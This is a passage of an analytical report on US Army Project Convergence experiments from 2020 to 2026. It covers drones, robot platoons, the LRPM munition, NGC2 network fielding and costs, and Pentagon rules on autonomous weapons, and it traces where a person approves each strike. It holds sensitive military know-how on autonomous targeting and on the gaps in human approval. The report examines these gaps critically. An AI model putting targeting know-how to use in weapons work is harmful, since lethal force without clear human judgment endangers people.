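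FIRESTORM had a related gap. It didn't accept the Air Force's A-10 attack aircraft as valid shooters for some of the targets that tanks had found, an Air Force expert told the magazine. If an A-10 overhead was the best choice for one of those targets, FIRESTORM would have recommended something worse, and an operator looking only at the screen wouldn't have known.

In 2021, engineers struggled to pass any data between the services. By 2022 more data was getting through, and staff had to work out who needed which part. Lieutenant General Scott McKean, who directed PC22, said the Army had expected access to data to be the challenge but found managing it "just as challenging", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Project Convergence Demonstration Moves Military Closer to ‘Kill Web’ Approach*.

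### The robotics platoon at PC-C4

In March 2024 a reporter for Defense News watched an infantry company attack a mock village at Fort Irwin. Two small Ghost-X drones, which look like toy helicopters, scouted ahead while the soldiers stayed hidden in the hills. A larger drone dropped three mortar rounds on a roof and released small rolling robots. Ground robots fired machine guns, and a robot dog walked out of the smoke to give the soldiers another view.

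General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, also watched the company. "It was amazing," he said, and he described the network behind it as simple and intuitive (Olay, 2024, *Promising experiment signals future integration of advanced tech into Army units*).

The fullest account from the unit's side is less tidy. Young and Winstead (2025), in *Human-Machine Integration*, describe the platoon that ran the machines, which had 18 infantry soldiers:

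| Part of the platoon | Soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4 | Directs the machines of both sections |
| Air section | 5 | One scout drone, one drone that drops bombs, and loitering munitions |
| Ground section | 9 | Three armed robots, two robot dogs and two small scout drones |

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes.

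Each armed robot needed two soldiers, one to operate it and one to control its gun. Each robot dog needed one operator. These operators could also fly the two small scout drones, but only when they weren't using the dogs. Based on these roles, and assuming one loitering munition in the air, the platoon could run about eight machines at a time, with more than two soldiers per machine. Young and Winstead call this the smallest crew thought to be effective.

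That is far more soldiers per machine than the Army claimed for EDGE22, where one operator controlled seven drones. The comparison is rough, since a robot with a machine gun needs closer attention than a drone on a search route, and the figure of 18 includes leaders and drivers. The figure still gives a better idea of what an infantry battalion would have to provide. The Army used 18 infantrymen to control the robots at PC-C4, although Alex Miller, the technology adviser, told Defense News that it wanted to use robots without "taking a single rifleman off" the line to control them.

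The air section had the simplest way of passing a target. A "hunter" team found it with the scout drone, a "killer" team attacked it with the bomb-dropping drone or a loitering munition, and the hunters checked the damage. All five soldiers fitted in one vehicle, so the teams could hand over targets by talking. Young and Winstead report "tremendous success" in destroying whole platoons and armoured vehicles before soldiers fired a shot, but they don't say how many attacks failed.

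Learning to use the equipment took about a week, and learning to repair faults took about two. Timing was harder because the platoon leader had to coordinate a line of drones in front, a line of ground robots behind them and the soldiers at the back. Riflemen often opened fire before the robots could draw the enemy's fire, which defeated the purpose of sending the robots first.

The machines also interfered with each other's radios. Miller told Defense News that the Army once jammed itself and a friendly drone swarm fell out of the sky. Engineers fixed the problem by turning on a feature that managed how the drones' Wi-Fi routed data. Young and Winstead want commanders to plan radio frequencies so that their equipment doesn't jam itself. They also found that ground robots could go farther when a drone relayed their signals. They would like a drone just for that job, though it would give the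 platoon one more machine to look after.

Young and Winstead didn't measure workload, and they give no figures for how long an operator could concentrate or how many targets operators missed while handling two tasks. These would have been especially useful for the dog operators, who sometimes joined a rifle squad to clear a building and had to watch both a screen and the room they were in.

### Mines, an ALTIUS and a battalion's map at PC-C5

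In 2025 the Army combined its separate experiments into one battle at Fort Irwin. The 82nd Airborne first seized ground with British and Australian troops. Parts of the 1st Armored Division then helped breach the enemy's obstacles and afterwards defended the captured position, according to Enoch and Miller.

Magnuson (2025) reports in *Army Experiment Brings Military Closer to Joint All-Domain Command, Control Goal* that drones in the breach mapped a minefield and marked each mine they found on the shared map. In the next stage, an autonomous vehicle would release small explosive drones, each to destroy one mine, and a robotic bulldozer would then check the lane. The Army's older method was to lay an explosive cord across the field, but minefields in Ukraine can be more than 900 metres deep, which is too far for the cord to reach.

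Mines suit this kind of target passing because they don't move, so a position that takes five minutes to reach the map is as useful as one that takes five seconds. The hard part is finding them all. If the drones detect 95 per cent of mines and a lane contains 20, the chance that they find every one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The bulldozer is therefore essential, and soldiers driving down the lane would depend on it more than on the map.

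It isn't clear how much of this sequence took place in the desert. Officials later showed it to reporters near Washington as a three-dimensional replay, which simulated some equipment that doesn't exist yet. Magnuson describes the mapping as part of the event but the release of the explosive drones as part of the replay. Enoch and Miller's article has a photograph of a staff sergeant preparing a breaching drone named GOBLIN for launch. None of these sources gives the number of mines found, missed or destroyed.

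The ALTIUS appeared again at PC-C5. Everstine writes in *Debrief* that the launched drones went ahead of the main assault to make first contact with the enemy, and that ground forces at the front launched the first of them. An Army photograph with the article shows a launcher named STILETTO preparing to fire an ALTIUS. The launcher's full name includes "target tracking observation system", so its drone was presumably there to find and follow targets. The photograph doesn't show what the drone found or which weapon received the information. Brigadier General Zachary Miller, the event's deputy director, said that all the launched effects were existing technologies with working payloads.

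Soldiers of the 1st Armored Division also tried out small drones. According to a caption in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025), Army researchers were still "aiming to deliver" target recognition software for such drones. So the soldiers probably had to find targets by watching the video themselves, four years after the robots at Yuma had used software to find targets.

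Progress on the shared map was more obvious. The Army had tried a basic version at PC-C4. At PC-C5 it extended the map to battalions, with one version for combat and another for logistics. Major General Patrick Ellis, who then led the Army's work on command systems, said a user could click on a dot and see everything the system had about it. For an enemy tank, this could include drone footage.

This addresses a weakness of the 2020 system, in which software could send a soldier its conclusion without the evidence. It could also reduce network traffic if the system sends footage only on request. But a soldier still has to click, wait for the footage and watch it, and the dot looks equally reliable whether or not anyone has watched the footage.

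A battalion has about 500 people, by Ellis's estimate, and the Army planned to move next to a division of almost 10,000. Lieutenant Colonel Tad Coleman, who commanded the armoured battalion, told Enoch and Miller that the aim was to get data "better and faster". This stated aim isn't evidence that the map worked for the soldiers using it.

Lieutenant General Joel Vowell, deputy commander of the Army's forces in the Pacific, said the services and partner nations had put different systems into one map, but that information-sharing policies and different classification levels still restricted what they could share. An American officer and an ally might therefore see the same dot on the map, while only the American could open the drone footage linked to it.

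## What did the July 2026 experiment show about launched drones?

In PC-C6, a whole division used the network that a single battalion had tried the year before. More than 8,500 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division went to Fort Irwin for ten days in July 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). Afternoon temperatures passed 100°F (38°C), and soldiers complained of a fine "moon dust" that stuck to everything, including their drones' lenses.

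They fought the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which is based at Fort Irwin, plays the enemy for visiting units, and could choose its own tactics. *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026) quotes Colonel Shaun Conlin, who coordinated the units taking part, on why the Army allowed "a lot more 'free play'". Conlin thought that strictly controlled experiments sometimes couldn't show whether something like NGC2 would hold up in combat. But free play makes results harder to compare, because if the enemy does something different every day, nobody can rerun the same battle without the drones to see how much they helped.

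*Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how a team of more than 100 people used computers to simulate part of the battle, generating messages from units that weren't there. These units included the 4th Infantry Division's sister divisions and parts of III Armored Corps, which the division belongs to. The team could turn the message traffic up or down, so it could load the network without deploying those units.

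The team was less able to simulate electronic attack. Its leader, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, hoped to have a better model of "non-kinetic" effects, such as jamming and cyberattack, by the next experiment. The opposing force used jammers against the soldiers' drones, but across the network as a whole, the amount of traffic was probably more realistic than the amount of jamming.

### The drones on offer

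The Army designed its air-launched effects to fly with a new scout helicopter. It cancelled that helicopter in February 2024 but kept the drones and moved them to the Black Hawk. Defense One's *The Army is equipping its Black Hawks to launch drones* (2025) reports a $43 million contract with Sikorsky, which makes the Black Hawk, for the hardware and software that crews need to operate drones in flight. The Black Hawk mainly carries troops and cargo, so drones that fly ahead would help it more than they would help a gunship.

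By PC-C6 the Army had a "portfolio" of launched effects, which it sorted by range (short, medium and long) and by payload (lethal or non-lethal).

The range classes had reached different stages:

- **Short range:** The Army made its first delivery to an operational unit around a user demonstration at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Yuma Proving Ground supports milestone user test of launched effects*.
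- **Medium range:** Black Hawk crews launched and controlled several drones over three days in Virginia in June 2026, as DVIDS's *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk* (2026) describes.
- **Long range:** Soldiers used a drone called the Disruptor in a May 2026 exercise, according to DVIDS's *The U.S. Army Integrates AEVEX Disruptor During Exercise Arcane Thunder 26* (2026).

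An Army official called the Virginia test the first time an Army helicopter had launched more than one launched effect. That seems to conflict with an account from Area-I's chief executive, who said one operator had flown four ALTIUS-600s from a Black Hawk years earlier. The official may have been referring only to the newer medium-range drones, or only to the launching system the Army built for this model of Black Hawk.

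The system combines a launcher called LEDGR, which fits both helicopters and ground vehicles, with a shared control system called UVC, which lets the crew operate whichever drone is in the tube. Engineers adapt each type of drone and vehicle once instead of adapting every drone to every vehicle, so five types of drone and four types of vehicle require nine adaptations instead of 20.

The Army said these two systems could allow it to use launched effects as early as fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). It also tried some faster, longer-range drones at PC-C6, but these were technology demonstrators with no formal programme to buy them.

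### A munition that flies like a drone

The portfolio's main lethal system is the Long-Range Precision Munition (LRPM), which combines a government-designed payload with the Altius-700, a larger relative of the ALTIUS-600. Ames (2026), in an Army article about test launches in Morocco, gives the LRPM a range of more than 290 km. The Aviationist gives 160 km for the armed Altius-700M, with a warhead of up to 33 lb (15 kg). The two figures may describe different configurations. Even the shorter range is about 15 times the Hellfire missile's 11 km.

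Fort Irwin was too small to settle the question. It covers about 2,600 square kilometres, equivalent to a square about 51 km across, so a munition could fly 160 or 290 km only by circling or by starting well outside the base.

The Army had fired the LRPM in Morocco two months earlier, during the African Lion exercise. It launched two on 2 May and three on 4 May, each time for a simultaneous strike. Ames describes this as "one-to-many control", meaning one operator handled several munitions in flight, and as a "wolfpack" made up only of LRPMs. He doesn't explain what data, if any, the munitions exchanged, and they could have arrived together without coordinating if somebody had given them the same arrival time.

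Roaten (2026), in *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*, adds that programme office staff launched the munitions in Morocco and handed them to soldiers for the last part of the flight. Roaten also reports that, apart from the pilot, only contractors and programme staff were to carry out the live fire at PC-C6, because the technology was new and risky. If the Army kept to that plan, the strikes at Fort Irwin showed that specialists could make the system work, but gave little evidence of how well an ordinary aviation unit could use it.

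### Two scouts and a lethal drone

The Army reported two demonstrations with the LRPM at PC-C6. In one, two scout drones with infrared sensors detected, identified, located and reported a threat, and an LRPM then struck it.

This was the clearest example of teamwork between launched drones at the event. It resembled the hunt-and-kill steps of the larger pack that the Army flew in 2022, when the strikes were only simulated. The Army had done something similar at EDGE in May 2021, when ALTIUS-600s located an air-defence system for larger drones to attack. The improvement by 2026 was in the equipment around the drones. The Army now had one launcher and one control system for both scouts and munitions, and a munition close to entering service.

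The U.S. Army calls the scouts' sensors "active/passive" infrared. A passive sensor detects the heat an object gives off, while an active one shines infrared light and detects the reflection. Having both could be useful at Fort Irwin in July, because around midday the ground can become about as warm as a parked vehicle, which then barely shows up on a passive sensor. An active sensor doesn't rely on a temperature difference, but an enemy with the right detector may notice its light. The Army didn't report how many vehicles the scouts found or missed, or what time of day they flew.

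It also left out how the three drones divided the work. The scouts may have sent the LRPM a position directly, or an operator may have read their report and typed the position in. The LRPM might then have flown to those coordinates, or used its own sensor for the final approach. These details would matter a great deal if the target was moving, because a truck driving at 36 km/h would be about 6 km from its reported position by the time a drone arrived ten minutes later.

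### The munition that "independently identified" its target

In a separate demonstration, a crewed aircraft launched an LRPM taken from the production line. The Army says the munition "independently identified and terminated a high-priority threat", but doesn't say who approved the target.

"Independently" could mean that the munition worked without scouts and had to find the target with its own sensor. It could also mean that its software recognised the target without a person looking at the picture. The contrast with the three-drone team suggests that the Army meant the first, but its article supports either reading.

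The difficulty of identifying the target depends on what else was nearby. If it was the only vehicle for kilometres, the software had to do little more than detect it. Picking out a missile launcher among trucks, wrecks and decoys would be much more impressive. The Army described the setting as a "contested environment" but did not say how many other vehicles were present or whether anyone was jamming the munition.

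Anduril released footage of an Altius-700 launching from a Black Hawk at PC-C6. The Aviationist reports that it shows a strike on what looks like an armoured ground vehicle, which is good evidence of a physical hit. It isn't clear which of the two demonstrations the footage shows. The Aviationist says the drone found the target autonomously, passed data across the formation and struck, which combines elements of both. The Army hasn't named every drone it used.

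The Army presents the shot with a "production-line" LRPM as evidence that the munition had moved past the prototype phase. But two weeks before PC-C6 began, Ames said the programme was still working under the Pentagon's rapid-prototyping rules, with the first deliveries to units due by the end of 2027. Both accounts can be true if a factory had started making the munition before the programme's formal status changed. Neither gives a production rate.

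The tests so far are enough to show that the LRPM can work, but the Army would need many more to know how reliable it is. Roaten counts the five launches in Morocco as the LRPM's fifth to ninth tests, so the two demonstrations at Fort Irwin brought the total to at least eleven. Even if all eleven worked, which nobody has claimed, a munition that fails one time in five would still have a 9 per cent chance of succeeding eleven times in a row (0.8¹¹).

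### Targets for the corps

The Army says its medium-range drones sent target coordinates through NGC2 to corps level in real time. A corps commands several divisions and has longer-range weapons, so it can strike targets far beyond the front. The Army had rehearsed part of this in a March 2026 experiment that passed data from an aircraft to an artillery unit.

But the simulation team stood in for at least some of the corps. The drones could still have sent real coordinates over a real network. It is less certain how a corps would have used them, because a simulated rocket battery is never busy, out of ammunition or waiting for clear airspace. The Army gave no delivery times or count of messages that failed to arrive.

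Soldiers gave DefenseScoop a different account. Its reporter spent four days at PC-C6, and none of the soldiers interviewed said the drones they tested were on the network. Some said the drones weren't connected, and others didn't know. Anduril said its own Bolt-M was connected.

These accounts concern different drones, so they don't contradict each other. The Army was describing aviation drones that fly ahead of helicopters. The soldiers had the Bolt-M, the Neros Archer and the Rogue 1, all small enough for a few people to carry and launch from the ground. A reporter couldn't learn from interviewing scouts in a valley whether a drone from a Black Hawk reached the corps.

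The interviews show how far NGC2 was from connecting everything. David Meyer, whose office helps choose the technologies for Project Convergence, told Borgeson that working with NGC2 had become "a basic entry requirement" for new equipment. Yet soldiers using some of the newest equipment at the event couldn't confirm that it did. Even if Anduril is right about the Bolt-M, a link is of limited use to an operator who doesn't know about it.

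The scouts didn't need the network for much of what they did. They launched one drone to find a vehicle and another to destroy it, and the operators could talk to each other, as the robotics platoon had at PC-C4. The scouts would have needed the network to hand a target to another unit or to check that the vehicle on the screen wasn't friendly.

### What the scouts got out of small drones

First Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair gave DefenseScoop the best example of a drone changing a fight. On the first day, his platoon lost two armoured vehicles, leaving it with one and a handful of soldiers on foot. They hid, set up a drone in a corner of the valley and "destroyed" enemy vehicles as they drove past. Dust and engine noise would have revealed a Bradley fighting vehicle, but the drone raised only a small puff of dust at take-off.

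Captain Dominic Sparkling's troop had 11 drones. Swarm software linked three of them so that one operator could fly them together, which freed other soldiers for different work. The Army had claimed more drones per operator for its air-launched packs, but here an ordinary cavalry unit had the drones in the middle of a battle. DefenseScoop doesn't report how autonomous the three drones were, or how well one person could watch three video feeds.

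Soldiers mostly flew much shorter distances than the makers advertise. Anduril lists a range of more than 12 miles (19 km) for the Bolt-M, and Sergeant Ramontez Bennett had flown it less than half that far. An Archer demonstration flight for the press lasted two minutes and covered several hundred yards. Part of the reason was that the division's other aircraft needed the same airspace, so the soldiers got short windows and used them for many brief flights instead of a few long ones. The short distances are therefore weak evidence of how far the drones could have flown.

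Heat was a more serious limit. Bennett said the Bolt-M would overheat if it stayed in the air too long and that he had to keep it moving while it searched, which is a problem because an operator may want it to hover and watch. Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was changing its procedures, software and cooling. The desert heat didn't stop every drone. The Perimeter 8, a larger hybrid-electric drone with water cooling, worked by day and night.

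Soldiers also lost their links behind ridges, when other radio signals interfered, and under jamming. Jamming is more effective when the drone is farther from the operator, because the drone's video signal weakens with the square of the distance while the signal from a stationary jammer stays the same. At 4 km, the video signal is a sixteenth as strong as at 1 km. Soldiers said that flying higher got the drone out of the jammers' reach. It may also have given the drone a clear line of sight over the ridges.

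When a link failed, the scouts sometimes carried the Archer's antenna up a hill to reconnect. Specialist Christopher Frank said this "might not be the smartest thing", since it could show the enemy where they were.

Weight was also a problem. On the first day, Frank's team tried to carry the Archer's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post and arrived exhausted. They settled on two batteries. If each battery gives one flight, that cut their available flights from 11 to two. A recommended load for the Rogue 1, with two aircraft, weighs about 30 lb (14 kg). According to DefenseScoop, soldiers carried an average of about 120 lb in the last years of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the Rogue 1 load would add a quarter. The scouts considered leaving a marksman's rifle behind to make room.

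Some of the trouble may have come from inexperience. The division kept the makers' staff out of the training area to see how soldiers fought without contractors beside them. Joe Ailinger, a spokesperson for Teledyne FLIR, which makes the Rogue 1, said the company had been told it had very little time to train the operators. One soldier said that assembly took up to ten minutes and that the video lagged by 30 seconds. Ailinger called the reported lag "suspect". If the soldier was right about it, the operator could hardly have used the video to hit a moving vehicle.

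This was almost the opposite of PC20, where engineers rewrote code every night. The soldiers' reports are better evidence of what a unit would experience soon after receiving the drones than of what the drones can do, because people couldn't always tell a fault in the machine from an operator's mistake. DefenseScoop's account of the drones also relies on only a little more than half a dozen soldiers.

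### The decision to field NGC2

On 29 July, the last day of PC-C6, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to more units. Major General Ellis, who had led the division through the event, called it "ready, but not done" in DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). His soldiers had kept some antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Other soldiers said certain applications lacked data they needed and connections dropped fairly often, but they liked the live position tracking and some of the AI tools.

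The Army made this announcement before its evaluators had finished. The Army Test and Evaluation Command was combining soldiers' comments with digital logs to check complaints about a program against what the program had done. When DefenseScoop later asked what PC-C6 had shown about NGC2, the command said it was still working on the results and had none to share. None appear to have come out since. When the Army made its decision, it did have the command's reports on earlier, smaller exercises.

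General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, said the Army would drop anything that didn't perform as advertised. Officials didn't say which parts they might drop. Joe Welch, who manages the purchase of command systems, thought it would be easier to provide software to high-level headquarters than to provide radios and rugged computers to small units. A scout platoon's drones would depend on those radios and computers.

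GAO, which published its audit three weeks later, found a similar imbalance in the money. The Army asked for about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026:

| Layer | What it does | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Gives users the shared map and other tools | $215 million |
| Data | Provides one source of data for the applications | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Supplies computers, storage and cloud access | $1,211 million |
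| Transport | Moves data by radio, satellite and other links | $1,742 million |

Infrastructure and transport made up 89 per cent of the request. Most of NGC2's cost is for equipment that has to survive heat, dust and jamming, though NGC2 is often described as software.

The Army's tentative goal was to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal year 2032. GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule beyond 2027 for which units would get it each year, and no estimate of the whole effort's lifetime cost. Officials put the cost of the 4th Infantry Division's equipment, software and licences at more than $1 billion. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost over $11 billion, excluding the four corps and any upkeep.

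The pace also looks tight. Officials based their yearly cost figures on equipping two units a year. At that rate, the Army would equip 12 units from 2027 through 2032, or 13 counting the 4th Infantry Division, which is two short of the goal.

DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but said the Army had already dealt with the gap in the schedule. The Pentagon said the Army now had a list of units by year and that officials were checking a cost estimate. The plan assumed that NGC2 "remains fully resourced".

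That assumption may not hold. DefenseScoop reports a request of nearly $4 billion for the next budget. The $904 million figure in Terrill (2026) covers only research and development. In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million for NGC2 applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). A week later, the head of the formation responsible for fielding the system said the timing depended on available resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

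*III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the start of the wider NGC2 rollout. I Corps, which is responsible for the Pacific, was to get all four layers, starting with software in October. III Armored Corps, which computers had partly simulated at Fort Irwin, began receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers in September, replacing a network that dates from 2004. It was therefore getting the links and servers that could carry a drone's target report, but not yet the NGC2 applications for acting on it.

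## Where in the chain did a soldier approve the shot?

An attack takes six steps. A person or machine has to detect an object, classify it (work out what it is and whose), rank it against other targets, pair it with a weapon, approve the attack, and fire. In every published account that identifies who approved the attack, it was a person. But several accounts leave out the approval step, including the Army's account of its two strikes with the Long-Range Precision Munition (LRPM) in July 2026.

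In the table, "software" under pairing means that a program recommended a weapon and a person could still refuse it.

| Demonstration | Detect | Classify | Rank | Pair | Approve | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC20: satellite to cannon | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person | Person |
| PC20: Gray Eagle with Dead Center | Software | Software | Unstated | Unstated | Person | Unstated |
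| PC20: truck with a remotely operated gun | Unstated | Unstated | Software | Software | Person | Person |
| PC21: ground robots and quadcopters | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person | Unstated |
| EDGE22: wolf pack | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Simulated |
| PC-C4: hunter and killer teams | Person | Person | Unstated | Person | Person | Person |
| PC-C6: Bolt-M | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
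| PC-C6: two scouts and an LRPM | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| PC-C6: LRPM alone | Probably software | Unclear | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Launched from a crewed aircraft |

Software's share of the work didn't rise steadily. In 2020, software did the first four steps for the cannon, but in 2026 the soldiers flying the Bolt-M, a small armed drone, did nearly everything themselves.

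### A few clicks in 2020

The satellite-to-cannon shot is the most fully documented. C4ISRNET reports that FIRESTORM showed the operators a target and a recommended weapon, and that they could accept or reject the recommendation with a few mouse clicks. Stars and Stripes reports that in a similar shot two days earlier, a commander made the decision and the soldiers at the cannon fired. The operators may have been acting on a commander's behalf. Neither account mentions anyone rejecting a recommendation.

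People had already assigned the satellites, sent the target message and, for a while, typed extra zeros into the grid references, so Stars and Stripes overstates a little when it writes that a human "finally became involved" at this point. But those people were passing on data, and their job didn't include judging whether the object was an enemy launcher. Unless operators had sent a drone for a second look, the person approving the shot was probably the first who had to make that judgment. In an ordinary call for fire, the observer makes it before radioing in the request.

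The gun crew came later in the chain and couldn't repeat the check because their target was 40 km away. A gunner in one of the trucks was better placed to check the target, which was visible in the gun's sights.

A single approval also had to cover whether the object was really a launcher, whether to attack it now, and whether the cannon was the right weapon. An artillery officer might think hard about the choice of weapon but assume the object was a launcher. C4ISRNET doesn't report whether the screen showed these as separate questions.

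It is also unclear how far the attack had gone by the time a person saw it. The network automatically loaded target data into the artillery's computers, possibly before anyone approved the shot. That would save time without removing the approval, as long as the guns did not fire before a soldier gave it.

### Strikes ordered from a phone

Soldiers on the ground at PC20 could also use the shared map on a phone or laptop to point a passing drone's sensors and order the drone to strike, Brigadier General Rugen told Breaking Defense.

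On 26 August, the Army practised passing control of a Gray Eagle between users at China Lake in California, according to C4ISRNET. The Hellfire shot that ended the campaign used such a handover.

A soldier who aims the drone's camera at a vehicle could do most of the judging, while the software mainly keeps the aircraft flying. The soldier has at least looked at the vehicle, and may also be able to see it directly. This makes the approval a stronger check on the target's identity than accepting a recommendation on a map.

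An observer who calls for artillery fire is making a request that the fire direction centre can refuse. But if a soldier can use a phone to order a drone strike, the software may not require anyone else to agree. Rugen described what the equipment allowed, but not who had permission to use it or whether the drone's usual operator could block a strike. In a real unit, a commander would presumably set those rules. They matter because the soldier with the phone may know the target well but not that a friendly patrol is behind it.

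### What the Army's leaders promised

When reporters at Yuma asked how the Army was applying the Pentagon's principles for the ethical use of AI, Brigadier General Coffman said that the technology to remove the human existed, but that the Army wouldn't take people out of decisions "of life or death on the battlefield". At PC20, he said, the AI located enemy targets, and "a human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target." C4ISRNET reports that the Army kept a human in the loop in all the engagements that used AI.

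General Murray told reporters that there would always be "a human involved" in a lethal decision. That promise was looser than Coffman's, which requires a person to agree to a particular target. Under Murray's wording, a commander who decides in the morning that drones may attack any rocket launcher in a valley is involved in every attack that follows, even without agreeing to each target. Murray may well have meant the same thing as Coffman, since he also spoke of keeping the human in the loop.

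A year later, Murray and Hagner wrote that human decision-making was Army policy, but their footnote cited Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons, and no Army regulation. Their claim may be accurate, but readers can't learn from the footnote what the policy requires.

Their view that the Army had to "develop the loop" before deciding where a person fits in it was reasonable for engineers who couldn't yet get two radios to exchange data. But building the loop involves many choices about approval, such as whether a picture travels with the coordinates and whether the chain stops or carries on when nobody answers. Those choices are harder to change once a whole division depends on the system. Murray and Hagner also expected future war to happen "at machine speed", which will make it harder to keep any step that waits for a person.

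### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets the Pentagon-wide rule. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It contains no general rule that a person must approve every target. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made the same point about the 2012 version and noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 version doesn't use it either.

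Judgment here is broader than control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes it as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

Suppose a commander learns that enemy rocket launchers are hidden in a valley with no civilians or friendly troops in it, and sends in a munition programmed to attack any launcher it finds in the next 30 minutes. The commander has used judgment about the place, the time and the kind of target, but nobody will approve the particular launcher that the munition hits. The directive doesn't forbid this. Whether the level of judgment is "appropriate" would depend partly on how reliably the software can distinguish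 a launcher from a lorry.

The directive sets more exact requirements for the equipment. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request the operator's input. The controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, and give the operator a clear way to switch functions off.

The directive defines three categories, which the Congressional Research Service matches to the more familiar phrases:

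| Directive's category | What the operator does | Familiar phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Monitors the weapon and can stop an attack | On the loop |
| Autonomous without that supervision | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks | Out of the loop |

A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need separate approval for every vehicle. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon can attack tanks within it. A weapon with permission to attack any tank of a certain model, wherever it finds one, is autonomous, because a model of tank doesn't count as a group.

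Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt unless they are also meant to have an autonomous mode. Some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. An air-launched drone that only jams radars could probably choose which radars to jam without needing this review.

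The directive would have applied to little of what the Army did at Project Convergence. Its definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so the Army could demonstrate an autonomous weapon at Fort Irwin without the second approval. It might still need the first approval, depending on how far development had gone.

The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. This leaves out scout drones, and arguably software like FIRESTORM, although both help decide what gets attacked. If two scouts misidentify a lorry as a launcher and an operator selects it because of their report, the munition that hits it has still worked as a semi-autonomous weapon should. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) discusses treating the whole chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The Army's experiments are a good reason to do so, because targets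 were often classified a long way from the weapon.

The Congressional Research Service says that American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing any. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* interprets the directive to mean that the military doesn't currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It found no reports that the military does authorise them, but no direct official denial either.

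### The revision ordered in 2026

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have changed the directive in 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still dated the latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews of it.

The update was due on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* was still urging the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons themselves. PC-C6 took place in July, while the update was pending, so the 2023 text applied to it.

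The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI within the chain of command. It doesn't require a person to approve each target. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is closer to a person supervising the system ("on the loop") than approving each target ("in the loop").

Congress may go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the military record the data and logic behind each target selection and log failures and near misses. It emphasises supervision and doesn't appear to require a person to approve every target. But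 the records would let an investigator establish whether a person or a program had picked the target, which the public accounts of PC-C6 leave out.

### The Bolt-M at Fort Irwin

DefenseScoop reports that the military required a person to be actively engaged in every decision involving AI on the Bolt-M drone. Anduril, which makes the drone, said it was "designed to explode when an operator tasks it to engage a target".

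The soldiers cared little about the difference between being "in the loop" and "on the loop". They watched video from ordinary or thermal cameras and decided for themselves what they were seeing and whether to strike it. Some of the drones could track a target automatically or fly home after losing contact, but the soldiers didn't describe software proposing targets to them.

Sergeant Ramontez Bennett said an operator had to be able to "describe what you see" to identify a target properly. He may have meant that the operator describes the target to a superior, who then approves the strike, or only that the operator must be sure of what it is. He wished the drone had better optics for this. Anduril answered that better sensors are often heavy or expensive, and the Bolt-M is a weapon that soldiers expect to lose.

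Bennett, a sergeant, also matched the weapon to the target, whereas at Yuma FIRESTORM recommended the weapon. He weighed present targets against future ones while flying the drone. If he used the drone on enemy soldiers and then met an armoured vehicle that a rifle couldn't stop, he would have nothing left to use against it.

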